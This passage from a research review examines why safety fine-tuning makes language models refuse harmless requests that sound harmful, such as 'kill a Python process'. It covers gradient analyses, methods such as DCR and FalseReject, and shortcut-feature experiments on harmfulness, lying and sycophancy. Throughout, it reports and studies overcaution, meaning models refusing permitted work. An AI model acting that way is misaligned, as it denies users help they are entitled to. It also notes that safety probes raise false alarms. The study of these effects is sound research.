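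A possible reason is that a stripped request differs from its harmful original in little except the harm, so a model has to use that difference to answer one and refuse the other. With a looser paraphrase, it can use another difference, such as harmful requests naming specific objects while harmless ones are vague. This would also explain why the stripped requests helped with maths problems, which they do not resemble. A model could still learn a new proxy from such pairs. For example, if GPT-4o often added "legally", the model could learn to answer whenever that word appears. None of the tests checked for this.

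### Why training on one request changes the answer to another

A model has one set of weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and uses it for every request. A change that makes the model refuse one request therefore affects others too. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe the effect of a single training step with an equation from earlier work on learning dynamics, the study of how each training example changes a model's predictions. Suppose the step trains the model to give response *y* to request *x*. For another request *x*′, the log-probability of the same response changes by approximately

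Δ log *π*(*y* | *x*′) ≈ −*η* · *A*(*x*′) · *K*(*x*′, *x*) · *G*(*x*, *y*)

The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. *G* measures how the model's raw scores for *x* differ from the training target, and *A* converts changes in the raw scores for *x*′ into changes in log-probability. *K* links the two requests by comparing how their outputs respond to a small change in each weight. If the same weights affect both outputs in the same way, *K* is large, and a step that teaches the model to refuse "How do I kill a person?" also makes it more likely to refuse "How do I kill a Python process?" If *K* is zero, the step does not change the second answer.

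Lu and colleagues apply the equation only to the first token of the response, because a reply that opens with "Sorry" will usually continue as a refusal. Computing *K* in full is impractical for a model with billions of weights, so they estimate it for the most likely tokens and a subset of the weights.

To see the spillover in practice, the researchers fine-tuned three base models, which had no safety training, on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful requests. All three also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that look harmful ("seemingly toxic" in the paper). In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, the probability of refusing a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% during training. These results fit the idea that fine-tuning makes refusals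 more likely in general, and more so for some requests.

Among 25 toxic prompts, 25 seemingly toxic ones and 25 ordinary ones, *K* was particularly high between the toxic and seemingly toxic prompts, and it stayed roughly constant throughout fine-tuning. The similarity was therefore already present in the base model, and training the model to refuse toxic prompts also made it refuse seemingly toxic ones. Even if a developer's harmful examples never mention computer processes, the model may treat "kill a process" like "kill a person" because of what it learned before fine-tuning.

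The measurement probably exaggerates how similar toxic and seemingly toxic requests are in general. Both sets of prompts came from XSTest, whose unsafe prompts closely copy its safe ones, while the ordinary prompts came from Alpaca and differ in form as well as content. Lu and colleagues also report only the overall size of *K*, which measures how strongly one request affects another but not whether refusal becomes more or less likely.

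Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, look at the direction of the effect. For a harmless request *x*, they define a margin that is positive when the model prefers a refusal to a helpful answer:

*m*(*x*) = log *p*(refusal | *x*) − log *p*(helpful answer | *x*)

A gradient lists how the loss on an example changes with each weight, and training moves the weights against it. Let *g*<sub>refuse</sub> be the gradient for refusing *x*, *g*<sub>help</sub> the gradient for answering it, and *ḡ* the combined gradient from harmful training requests. One small step on the harmful requests changes the margin by approximately

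Δ*m*(*x*) ≈ *η* ⟨*g*<sub>refuse</sub> − *g*<sub>help</sub>, *ḡ*⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is larger the more two gradients point the same way. The model moves towards refusing *x* if the harmful gradient lines up better with the gradient for refusing *x* than with the gradient for answering it. Chen and colleagues found that this was the case in Llama 2 7B Chat for harmless requests that look harmful. The gradients from harmful requests also resembled one another closely, partly because refusals repeat the same phrases, so their effects add up over training. Gradients from ordinary requests pointed in many different directions.

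This helps to explain why a model can refuse a request even after training on the right answer to it. Each counterexample pushes the model towards answering one harmless request, while all the harmful examples together push it back towards refusing. Controlled experiments are a better way to find out how many counterexamples it takes to outweigh the harmful examples.

### Separating the two kinds of request before safety training

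Lu and colleagues try to weaken the link between harmful and seemingly toxic requests before the model learns to refuse anything. Their method, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), adds a short training stage with 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from another dataset. This stage works on the activations in a middle layer, keeps the later layers fixed, and does not teach refusals.

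The loss in this stage depends on the cosine similarity between pairs of prompts. It penalises a similarity below 0.75 for two prompts of the same kind, and above 0.25 for a harmful prompt paired with a seemingly toxic one. The penalty is larger for pairs further from their target, so training concentrates on the prompts that the model confuses most. The stage takes less than a minute, and ordinary safety fine-tuning follows.

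Lu and colleagues compared DCR with safety fine-tuning alone and with safety fine-tuning that included counterexamples. The counterexamples were the same harmless XSTest prompts that DCR used.

| Model | Training | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Safety fine-tuning | 28% | 72% |
| | With counterexamples | 31% | 77% |
| | DCR, then safety fine-tuning | 17% | 81% |
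| Qwen2.5 7B | Safety fine-tuning | 66% | 95% |
| | With counterexamples | 47% | 95% |
| | DCR, then safety fine-tuning | 29% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | Safety fine-tuning | 41% | 93% |
| | With counterexamples | 41% | 91% |
| | DCR, then safety fine-tuning | 15% | 91% |

With DCR, all three models refused fewer harmless prompts and were about as safe or safer. For the smallest model, the paper reports a refusal rate of 17%, but its additional tables give 7% in what should be the same setting. The higher figure is probably right, because GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each judged 20% of the responses to be refusals. Their judgments also make it unlikely that DCR's advantage comes from counting refusals by keyword.

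The counterexamples had surprisingly little effect. The models still refused 16% to 26% of the XSTest prompts they had been trained on. The 248 stripped requests of Xue and colleagues had a much larger effect with a similar number of examples. One difference is that the stripped requests were made from harmful requests in the training data, whereas the XSTest prompts had no counterparts there. The experiments also used different models and amounts of ordinary data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

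DCR lowered Llama 3's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 56% to 51%, and a model that compared responses chose those from the version without DCR slightly more often.

Lu and colleagues also offer a proof that making the activations less similar reduces *K*. The proof fails because one step assumes that the product of two vectors' lengths cannot exceed their inner product by more than a small error. This is false for perpendicular vectors of length 1, since the product of their lengths is 1 and their inner product is 0. The case for the mechanism therefore depends on measurements. *K* between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts fell substantially after the DCR stage, but the seemingly toxic prompts came from XSTest, so the model had already trained on them.

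DCR did less well in a later comparison. Chen and colleagues applied it to three chat models and compared it with plain fine-tuning on 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 seemingly toxic requests. The models trained with DCR answered more harmless requests in only 7 of 15 comparisons, and they scored lower in all six safety comparisons. DCR is designed to separate the two kinds of request before safety training, which was no longer possible because these models had already been through it. The results do not contradict the original experiment, but they suggest that DCR is of little use for fixing a model that has already had safety training.

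Plain fine-tuning did well on some of these models. With it, the share of hard OR-Bench prompts that Llama 2 7B Chat answered rose from 26% to 66%. The share reached 73% with DCR and 77% with GOAL, Chen and colleagues' method. GOAL adds a contrastive loss. It also removes from the gradients of seemingly toxic requests any component that lies along the main directions of the gradients of harmful requests. But on Google's Gemma 7B, plain fine-tuning lowered the share from 62% to 58%, while GOAL raised it to 70%. Half of the seemingly toxic training prompts came from OR-Bench's hard set, so these results don't show how well the methods work on unfamiliar kinds of requests.

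### Datasets with both safe and unsafe requests

Many public safety datasets include harmful requests or harmless requests that look harmful, but not both. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier training sets. Four have harmful requests but no harmless ones that look harmful, two have harmless requests that look harmful but no harmful ones, and two have both.

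Their own dataset has 1,200 requests of each kind. For the harmless half, a model rewrote OR-Bench prompts until a safety classifier flagged them but a separate judge still considered them harmless. A professional reviewer accepted 91% of a sample of 200. To see what each half contributes, Li and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B model that had no safety training on 2,400 examples of one kind, the other, or both. The table shows their results averaged over several test sets.

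| Training data | Unsafe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Seemingly harmful requests only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

Replacing half of the harmful requests with harmless ones cut false refusals by about half and added 2.3 percentage points of unsafe responses. Including both kinds of request is not enough by itself. Fine-tuning on a random sample of 2,400 examples from WildJailbreak, a much larger dataset that also has both, led to 17.7% unsafe responses and 36.8% false refusals. The harmful and harmless halves of the new dataset come from different sources, so a model might still tell them apart by style or topic instead of by harm.

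*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also starts from harmful requests, but keeps less of each one than Xue and colleagues do. One model lists the people, places, objects and concepts in a harmful prompt and how they are related. A second model uses this list to write a harmless prompt that looks dangerous, and a third judges whether it is actually dangerous. The prompt is kept only if at least one of several test models refuses it and a final check finds it harmless. This produced about 16,000 prompts in 44 categories. Human reviewers checked the roughly 1,100 prompts in the test set.

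The training responses are also unusual, because each one distinguishes safe from unsafe readings of the request, answers the safe reading in detail, explains the risks of the unsafe one and closes with a note of caution. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 from FalseReject. Adding the FalseReject examples raised Llama 3 8B's score on harmless OR-Bench prompts from 45% to 65%, and its score on FalseReject's own test set from 57% to 99%. Safety scores held steady or improved slightly. Two of the smaller models have the same pair of OR-Bench scores, 56.48% and 69.60%, which looks like a copying error.

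These scores do not establish that the models learned to recognise harm. The measure counts full answers to harmless prompts and refusals of harmful ones as successes. For both kinds of prompt, it also counts "safe partial compliance", a reply that engages with the request but leaves out anything dangerous. A model could score 100% on both by giving every request a careful partial answer, without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and the training responses teach much that style. This may still be a good outcome for users, since the model avoids harm and offers something useful.

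López-Ávila and colleagues match harmful and harmless requests more closely and test each kind separately. They wanted the model Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer other political questions. Training it only on refusals worked badly. In one run, refusals of harmful political requests rose from 9% to 85%, but refusals of XSTest's safe prompts also rose, from 2% to 74%.

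They then had a model turn each harmful training request into two new requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. They trained the model being fine-tuned to keep its predictions on the harmless requests close to its original ones, so that its behaviour on them would be preserved. The test used 1,539 further pairs, made in the same way from an earlier collection of prompts. Adding 4,986 of the harmless requests to the training data lowered the refusal rate from 32.94% to 4.16% on harmless test requests and from 91.88% to 87.72% on harmful ones. The model wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless requests and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones.

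Both requests in each pair are on the same topic, so a model that refused all political requests could not produce this result. The model must use something that differs within the pairs, such as the request for persuasion or the wording that goes with it. The evidence covers one topic and mainly one model. The same method also generated the training and test pairs, so the model could do better on the test by learning phrasing habits that distinguish the generator's harmless requests from its harmful ones. Those habits might not help it with requests that people write themselves.

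## Does the more salient feature win?

Whichever feature a model learns was evidently easy for it to use in some sense, so calling that feature salient afterwards explains nothing. A proper test has to measure salience before training, then train the model on data where either feature predicts the label. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) ran such a test on image networks in *What shapes feature representations?*, using pictures of single objects that varied across ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures.

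They first probed networks with random weights. Even an untrained network's activations differ from picture to picture, so a probe can read features from them. Colour was easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on pictures in which two features predicted the label equally well. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. Afterwards, a probe could read colour almost perfectly but shape much less well, and in some layers shape was harder to read than before training. When shape and texture predicted the label together, shape was easier to read. In both cases, the feature that was easier to read after training had also been easier to read in the untrained network.

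The first experiment covered only two pairs of features, and it used a probe, which detects what a network retains but not necessarily what decides its answer. Hermann and Lampinen therefore ran a second experiment, on strings of 32 bits, to measure directly which feature the network used. Half of the bits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute, and the other half carried a hard feature, which depends on whether certain bits differ. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of the examples, but the network already relied more on the easy feature when the easy feature matched the label in only 80%.

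That network was trained on only 256 examples, perhaps too few to learn the hard feature properly. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, ran a similar experiment at several sizes and found that small networks used the more reliable feature in every case when trained on at least 80,000 examples. A network can therefore use an easy feature over a more reliable one, but more data can reverse this if the data include cases where the two features predict different answers.

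### Making a feature larger without making it more informative

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it agrees with the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They built each input *x* from a shortcut feature *z*<sub>s</sub> and a core feature *z*<sub>c</sub>:

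*x* = *α*<sub>s</sub> *z*<sub>s</sub> *w*<sub>s</sub> + *α*<sub>c</sub> *z*<sub>c</sub> *w*<sub>c</sub>

Here *w*<sub>s</sub> and *w*<sub>c</sub> are random directions of length 1, and the sign of each *z* gives evidence about the label. Raising *α*<sub>s</sub> makes the shortcut feature larger in the input but no more predictive of the label, so the best possible classifier relies on it just as much as before.

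When both features agreed with the label 90% of the time, the networks favoured the larger one. They still relied on the larger feature too heavily when it was 64 times as large as the other but agreed with the label only 85% of the time. The bias grew with the number of layers and was small in linear networks. A standard image network gave a similar result on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape carried one of the features. It favoured the larger shape even when that shape's colour was the less reliable predictor of the label.

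*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a two-layer network. An easy linear feature eventually suppresses a harder one, and it always dominates when the correlation is at its maximum.

Language models are transformers, unlike most of the networks above. Paren compared small transformers with simpler networks on features that depend on whether a hidden subset of bits has an odd sum. Such a feature is harder to extract when there are more bits to search through. The transformers were less sensitive than the simpler networks to wrong labels, but more sensitive to how hard the feature was to extract. They also had about 35 times as many weights and were trained with different settings, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

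Paren also lists several competing definitions of a simple feature. Some researchers count the straight pieces in the boundary a classifier needs, some count the weights needed to learn the feature, and others, like Hermann and Lampinen, measure how well a probe can read it before training. Paren expects these measures to mostly agree outside specially constructed problems. In text, however, two natural measures of salience disagree quite often.

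### A tournament between 37 text features

Safety fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on a great deal of text, so the comparable measurement is of the model's activations just before fine-tuning. The 37-feature study made that measurement and also ran the contests, mainly on Qwen3-1.7B. A researcher carried out the study in 2026, partly with an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

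Each feature has two values. A passage can be in Spanish or English, contain code or not, sound confident or hesitant, and give harmful or harmless advice. Nine of the 37 features are marks that a program can add exactly, such as all capital letters, one planted word ("walnut"), or leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits so that "test" becomes "t35t". The 37 features make 666 pairs, and 663 of these could fill all four cells of a two-by-two grid of their values.

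To compare language and code, for example, the researcher trained a classifier to give one label to Spanish code and another to English prose, then tested it on the conflict cases, Spanish prose and English code. Neither feature is the intended one here. The researcher trained a second classifier on the opposite pairing, English code against Spanish prose. Two pairings for each of 663 feature pairs make 1,326 contests.

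Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each feature separately. Both classes used the same pool of topics, so a passage's topic could not indicate its label.

The researcher trained classifiers in two main ways. One was to fine-tune the whole model to answer whether a passage belongs to category X or Y. The other was to train a probe on the unchanged model's activations, averaged over all the tokens in the passage.

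The result of each contest is a margin, measured in log-odds. For features *f* and *g*, it is

*M*(*f*, *g*) = ½ · [ ln( *p*<sub>1</sub>(*f*) / *p*<sub>1</sub>(*g*) ) + ln( *p*<sub>2</sub>(*f*) / *p*<sub>2</sub>(*g*) ) ]

where *p*<sub>1</sub>(*f*) is the probability that the classifier gives to the label *f* calls for in the first conflict cell, and so on. In practice, each term is an average over many passages. The unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms.

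Suppose the classifier learned to output X for Spanish code and Y for English prose. If it relies on language, it should output X for Spanish prose and Y for English code. If it gives X a probability of 0.98 on Spanish prose, the first term is ln(0.98/0.02), about 3.9. If it gives Y a probability of 0.90 on English code, the second term is ln(0.90/0.10), about 2.2. The margin is their average, about 3.0 nats in favour of language.

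Averaging the two cells cancels any general leaning towards one label, because a leaning towards X favours language in one cell and code in the other. But it also makes a margin near zero ambiguous, because the "either" and "both" rules from the violent-words example give the same answer in both conflict cells and could produce a margin of zero too.

The study's main idea is that one number per feature, its feature strength *s*, can predict all these margins:

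*M*(*f*, *g*) ≈ *s*<sub>*f*</sub> − *s*<sub>*g*</sub>

Chess ratings work in a similar way. Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result. If language beat code by 6 nats and code beat hedging by 3, language should beat hedging by about 9. The researcher found the strengths by least squares, which minimizes the total squared error in the predicted margins. Only the differences between strengths matter, since adding 10 to every strength would leave the predictions unchanged.

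To test this, the researcher fitted the strengths without one pair, predicted that pair's winner, and repeated the process for every pair.

| | Fine-tuned model | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of a left-out pair's winner | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If *f* beats *g* and *g* beats *h*, then *f* beats *h* | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Rank correlation with other models | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in each of the first two rows. Passage length predicted the winner 53% of the time, while topic and paragraph layout predicted it 50% of the time. A predictor based on vocabulary was right about 67% of the time. The researcher attributes this to features like language and code, whose two values have quite different vocabularies.

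The last row uses 100 pairs to compare the ranking in Qwen3-1.7B with rankings in four other models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B. The agreement is high for models from different developers, though the write-up is inconsistent about whether the comparisons covered all 37 features or an earlier list of 21.

These predictions cover new pairings of features that have already competed in many other pairs. A feature outside the 37 has no measured strength until someone tests it. The strengths come from contest results, so they summarise which features win without explaining why. To look for an explanation in salience, the researcher compared the strengths with the unchanged model's activations.

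### Why a probe follows the larger shift

A short calculation explains most of the probe's behavior. Suppose each feature moves a passage's averaged activations by a fixed amount in a fixed direction. Spanish adds a vector *a* to a baseline *c*, and English subtracts it. Code adds a vector *b*, and prose subtracts it. Spanish code then lies at *c* + *a* + *b*, and English prose at *c* − *a* − *b*.

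A probe scores a passage by multiplying its activations by a set of weights and adding up the results. If training strongly penalises large weights, as it did here, the weights point roughly along the difference between the two class averages, 2(*a* + *b*). The factor of 2 does not affect which label wins, so we can drop it. Measured from the midpoint *c*, Spanish prose lies at *a* − *b*, and its score is

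(*a* + *b*) · (*a* − *b*) = |*a*|² − *a*·*b* + *b*·*a* − |*b*|² = |*a*|² − |*b*|²

The middle terms cancel, whatever the angle between the two vectors. A positive score means the label of Spanish code, so the probe follows language if *a* is longer than *b*. English code then gets the same score with the opposite sign, so the probe also follows language in that case.

Suppose *a* has length 3 and *b* has length 1. A conflict case then scores 9 − 1 = 8. If the vectors are perpendicular, a Spanish code passage from the training classes scores 9 + 1 = 10. The conflict case therefore scores almost as high as the training example, even though one of its two features indicates the other class. This happens because the lengths are squared, so a shift three times as long counts nine times as much.

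The result also has the form of a difference between two strengths, each proportional to a squared length. This would explain why one number per feature works so well for probes. More examples from the same two cells would not help the weaker feature, because they would not change the class averages.

The measurements fit the calculation well. For each feature, the researcher took the difference between the average activations for its two values, balanced so that the other feature cancelled out. The size of this difference closely tracked the feature's strength in probes. Even the odd features, such as capital letters, leetspeak and a planted random string, were about as strong as their effect on the activations implied. The fit is only approximate because real features don't combine purely by addition and the probe's weights don't point exactly along the difference between class averages.

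Probes are linear models, and Hermann and colleagues found that linear models have little bias towards the larger feature. The probes in the 37-feature study probably behaved differently because their training data contained no examples in which the two features disagreed. Hermann and colleagues' training data contained many such examples, from which a linear model could learn how well each feature predicted the label.

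Developers use probes to watch for harmful requests, and two studies suggest that these probes put too much weight on how a request sounds. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful. The calculation predicts this if alarming words shift the activations more than harmful intent does. But some of the false alarms may simply come from a poorly chosen threshold. The second study also found that a threshold chosen on one dataset does not carry over to another, so a probe can flag too many prompts even if it ranks them reasonably well.

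### Why activation size predicts fine-tuning less well

When two features co-occur, fine-tuned models often learn a different one than probes do. Across the 37 features, strengths in fine-tuned models and strengths in probes have a rank correlation of 0.63, down from 0.87 on the earlier list of 21 features. The drop comes mainly from features the researcher added later, especially the planted marks and the safety features.

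Planted marks do much better under fine-tuning than their average effect on the activations suggests. One probable reason is that averaging dilutes a shift confined to a single token. In a 100-token passage, a planted word might shift the activations by 10 at its own position and have no effect elsewhere, for an average shift of 0.1. A formal style that shifts every token by 1 would have an average shift of 1. The squared lengths of these average shifts are 0.01 for the word and 1 for the style.

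A fine-tuned model can learn to pick out the planted word and base its answer on that instead of averaging. It can do this through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on particular earlier tokens. The researcher suggests attention as an explanation but could not establish the cause.

The size of a feature's effect on the activations at the last token of the question, just before the model answers, predicts the feature's strength under fine-tuning better than the average effect over the passage does. The rank correlation is 0.85 at the last token and 0.63 for the average. By the last token, the model has already gathered information from the whole passage.

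Fine-tuning also changes the activations, so their size beforehand describes only the starting point. Even after fine-tuning, the size of a feature's activations is an unreliable guide to how much the model uses the feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on an easy and a hard feature. The networks learned the hard feature, but a plot of the two main directions in their activations showed almost nothing of it.

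In a request like "How do I kill a Python process?", only "kill" is alarming. It is a single word, like the planted "walnut", whereas Spanish affects every sentence. A probe on averaged activations may therefore underestimate how easily fine-tuning can link refusal to a single word, at least in long requests.

### Harmful advice, lying and sycophancy rank near the bottom

Language and leetspeak are among the strongest features, while harmfulness, lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI are among the weakest. If harmful advice in a training set is always in Spanish and harmless advice always in English, a classifier trained on it will very probably sort texts by language.

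The low rank is worrying for anyone building a safety classifier. However, "harmfulness" in this study means that following the advice in a passage would probably hurt someone, which is different from a user's harmful intent. The 37 features also do not include violent wording, so the study does not test the word "kill" against the intention to kill.

The researcher also tested whether these features lost because they were too faint, using more extreme passages for the 33 features that allowed them. Every sentence in the lying passages became an absurd falsehood, and one passage was about clockwork engines buried under the Atlantic that cause the tides. A classifier trained on a mixture of lying and emotional tone still labelled that passage by its flat tone, with a margin of 5.6 nats.

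Making the losing feature more intense moved the result towards it by an average of 3.7 nats for fine-tuned models and 0.22 nats for probes. Clear wins under fine-tuning are often by 10 to 30 nats, so they survived, but 58% of the near ties changed winner. Only one of the 663 probe contests did. Even a small model can presumably tell that a claim about clockwork tides is false, so lying probably doesn't lose only because models fail to notice the lies.

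When the researcher trained probes at different layers, lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference were among the weakest features throughout. Language was strong in the early and late layers but fell sharply in the middle ones. Harmfulness also varied more there.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives a different picture of sycophancy. The paper examines ways of getting true-or-false judgements from a model without giving it correct labels for the task. One method looks for a direction in the activations along which the "yes" and "no" versions of the same statement get opposite, confident scores. Truth could produce this pattern, but so could other features, and the method has no labels to tell them apart.

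Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They added an extra feature to one of the solutions, chosen at random. When the feature was a character in the prompt agreeing with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They infer that sycophancy is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

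The two results are compatible if salience depends on the task as well as the feature. In the maths test, the model has to judge whether a solution is correct, and somebody's agreement is relevant to that question but tense isn't. In the 37-feature study, the labels X and Y have no meaning of their own. The two kinds of sycophancy also differ. In the maths test a character endorses a solution, while in the 37-feature study a reply goes along with a user's false claim.

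Canavan and colleagues found the same pattern with political statements. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked whether they were true. The researchers rightly call salience a hypothesis for why this happened, because they judged which feature was more salient from the results themselves. An 8-billion-parameter model may also not know whether many of the statements are true.

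When the researcher repeated the safety features' contests with a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, all of the features became stronger under fine-tuning. Harmfulness gained a lot and became more competitive, while the others gained less and mostly stayed weak. The probe results improved less than the fine-tuning results. Qwen3.6-27B is about 16 times the size of Qwen3-1.7B, but it also belongs to a later generation, so its training may account for part of the change.

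If the trend continues, the largest current models may learn to rely on harm much more easily than these experiments suggest. That would be consistent with how rarely leading models now refuse harmless requests, but developers have also changed their training data, which could also explain the low refusal rates. No one has run these experiments on models that large.

### When one number per feature is not enough

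Which feature a model learns in fine-tuning can depend on how the two features are paired. When happy texts were confident and sad texts were hesitant, the model learned mood, but when happy texts were hesitant and sad texts were confident, it learned confidence. If each feature had a single strength, the model would have learned the same feature from both pairings.

The winner also reversed in a few other pairs, including sycophancy against hedging and sycophancy against remarks in parentheses. Reversals were more common when the two features had related effects on the activations, although many related pairs kept the same winner. The researcher looked for a rule that would predict the reversals but found none.

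Probes almost never behaved like this, and the calculation above shows why. Reversing the pairing changes the probe's direction from *a* + *b* to *a* − *b* and the conflict case from *a* − *b* to *a* + *b*, so their dot product is still |*a*|² − |*b*|². A fine-tuned model can do more than add two shifts. It could, for example, learn a combination such as "cheerful and sure of itself" as a single feature, which may be easy to recognise for one pairing but not for the other. The study did not test this explanation.

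The reversals mean that a developer cannot use a feature's rank alone to predict what a model will learn from safety data. Suppose harmful examples are hesitant and harmless ones confident in one dataset, and the reverse is true in another. The model might learn harmfulness from one dataset and tone from the other, even though both contain the same two features.

When two features were nearly tied in strength, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave one fixed answer to nearly every input and was no more accurate than guessing. This suggests that training failed. If the model had given a fixed answer only on conflict cases, it could have been following the "either" or the "both" rule. In other near ties, training again on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned, which is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

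Real training data also contain far more than two features. The researcher tested one version with six features, each marking its own class. The probes matched the fine-tuned models less closely, and how well they matched depended on which layer the probe used. A ranking based on pairs may therefore be of little use for predicting what a model learns from a dataset in which a topic, a writing style and several stock phrases all accompany harmful intent.

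### From labels to refusals

In nearly all these contests, a classifier chooses a label, whereas safety fine-tuning teaches a model how to respond. The researcher also ran some tests of behaviour, in which the model learned to respond differently to each class of text, cheerfully or gloomily in some tests and truthfully or falsely in others. When one feature in a pair was clearly stronger than the other, whichever feature had won the labelling contest also determined the behaviour every time.

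Three further tests used refusal, caution and disclosure as the behaviours. Based on a judge model's ratings, refusals appeared to follow the winning feature about 92% of the time, caution 80% and disclosure 78%. When the questions were put into a chat format, the same feature won in 91 of 100 pairs. The winners were also similar after one form of preference training. However, counterexamples and prompts that name a feature sometimes shifted the model's choice towards a weaker feature.

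The refusal result is the closest the study comes to safety fine-tuning, and it suggests that a model learns when to refuse much as it learns when to answer X. But the behaviour tests used the earlier list of 21 features, which seems to have lacked most of the safety features, and included only pairs with a clear favourite. They show that a stronger feature can determine when a model refuses, but not whether harmful intent would win against a violent word in a model that already has some safety training.

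The researcher thought of the experiments and wrote the report, but AI systems ran most of the experiments and often misunderstood their instructions. The researcher read the AI's reports, checked whether the designs made sense and confirmed some of the main numbers by rerunning the code, but did not review the code in detail. They put the chance that the overall story is correct at around 80%, and think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

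The researcher is most concerned about the AI-written passages, which received only spot checks. Errors in them could make the safety features look weaker than they are. Judging whether a passage's advice would cause real harm is much harder than recognising Spanish, and a model with safety training may tone down harmful advice when asked to write it. A feature with faint or mislabelled examples would then lose partly because of the data. The exaggerated passages offer some reassurance, since lies too absurd to mislabel still lost to emotional tone, but other errors could have gone unnoticed.

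## How often must the two features come apart in the training data?

Most contests in the 37-feature study used training data in which the two features always matched. Real data usually include some exceptions. A general collection of instructions may contain harmless questions about killing weeds or killing time, which are counterexamples to the rule that violent words call for a refusal. Training data presumably need to include such cases often enough, but "often" can refer to three different quantities.

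Suppose a developer's general data contain 20 harmless requests with the word "kill", each paired with an answer. In the safety data, one in 20 harmful requests also contains the word, and each of those is paired with a refusal. The table shows what happens when the developer increases the number of harmful requests from 100 to 2,000.

| | 100 harmful requests | 2,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
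| How common the word is | 25 requests | 120 requests |
| How strongly it goes with refusal | 20% refused | 83% refused |
| Number of counterexamples | 20 | 20 |

The extra safety data make the word more common and turn it into a strong predictor of refusal, even though the developer has removed no counterexamples. An experiment that varies only the amount of safety data therefore changes both the word's frequency and how strongly it predicts refusal.

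### How much evidence a harder feature needs

The models that McCoy and colleagues tested relied on shared words, even though about 10% of the relevant training examples contradicted that shortcut. BERT, an early language model, apparently had better information available, since probes can recover who did what to whom from its activations with over 90% accuracy. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021), Lovering, Jha and colleagues proposed that which feature a fine-tuned model uses depends on both how easily the model can extract each feature before fine-tuning and how much evidence against the proxy the training data contain.

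They measured the evidence as the share of all training examples that have the proxy feature without the intended one. In the refusal example, these examples are harmless requests that contain violent words.

For ease of extraction, they used a form of description length. Imagine sending someone the label of every example, block by block. Before each block, both sides train the same classifier on the labels sent so far, so the sender only needs enough bits to make up for what the classifier gets wrong:

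MDL = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log₂ *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(labels in block *i*)

Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that a classifier trained on the earlier blocks gives to the correct labels. A label predicted with a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.015 bits, and a pure guess costs 1 bit. A feature that the model picks up after a few examples therefore has a small total. The comparison between the two features is a ratio:

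relative extractability = MDL(proxy) / MDL(intended)

A ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract. Lovering and colleagues trained all of the model's weights when computing these totals, so their measure reflects how quickly fine-tuning can pick up a feature, which a probe on unchanged activations may not.

The first experiments used small networks and sequences of ten numbers, and the proxy was always the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was slightly above 1, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of its 200,000 training examples were counterexamples. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, sending the labels took about 398,000 bits, compared with about 370 for the proxy, so the ratio was only 0.001. (Sending the labels without a classifier would have taken 200,000 bits,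 but classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted.) In that case, the network kept relying on the number 2 even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

In the next experiments, the models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 20 datasets of artificial English sentences. In one dataset, the intended feature was whether "ever" appears in a position where grammar allows it, and the proxy was whether the sentence contains a negation. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both features. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" contains a negation but is ungrammatical, so it is a counterexample.

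For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues found the lowest rate of counterexamples at which the model's F-score (a combination of precision and recall) exceeded 0.99. The more extractable the intended feature was, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between extractability and the required rate was −0.82 for BERT and −0.50 for GPT-2, with three other models in between. When the intended feature was clearly the easier one, models learned it from data with no counterexamples.

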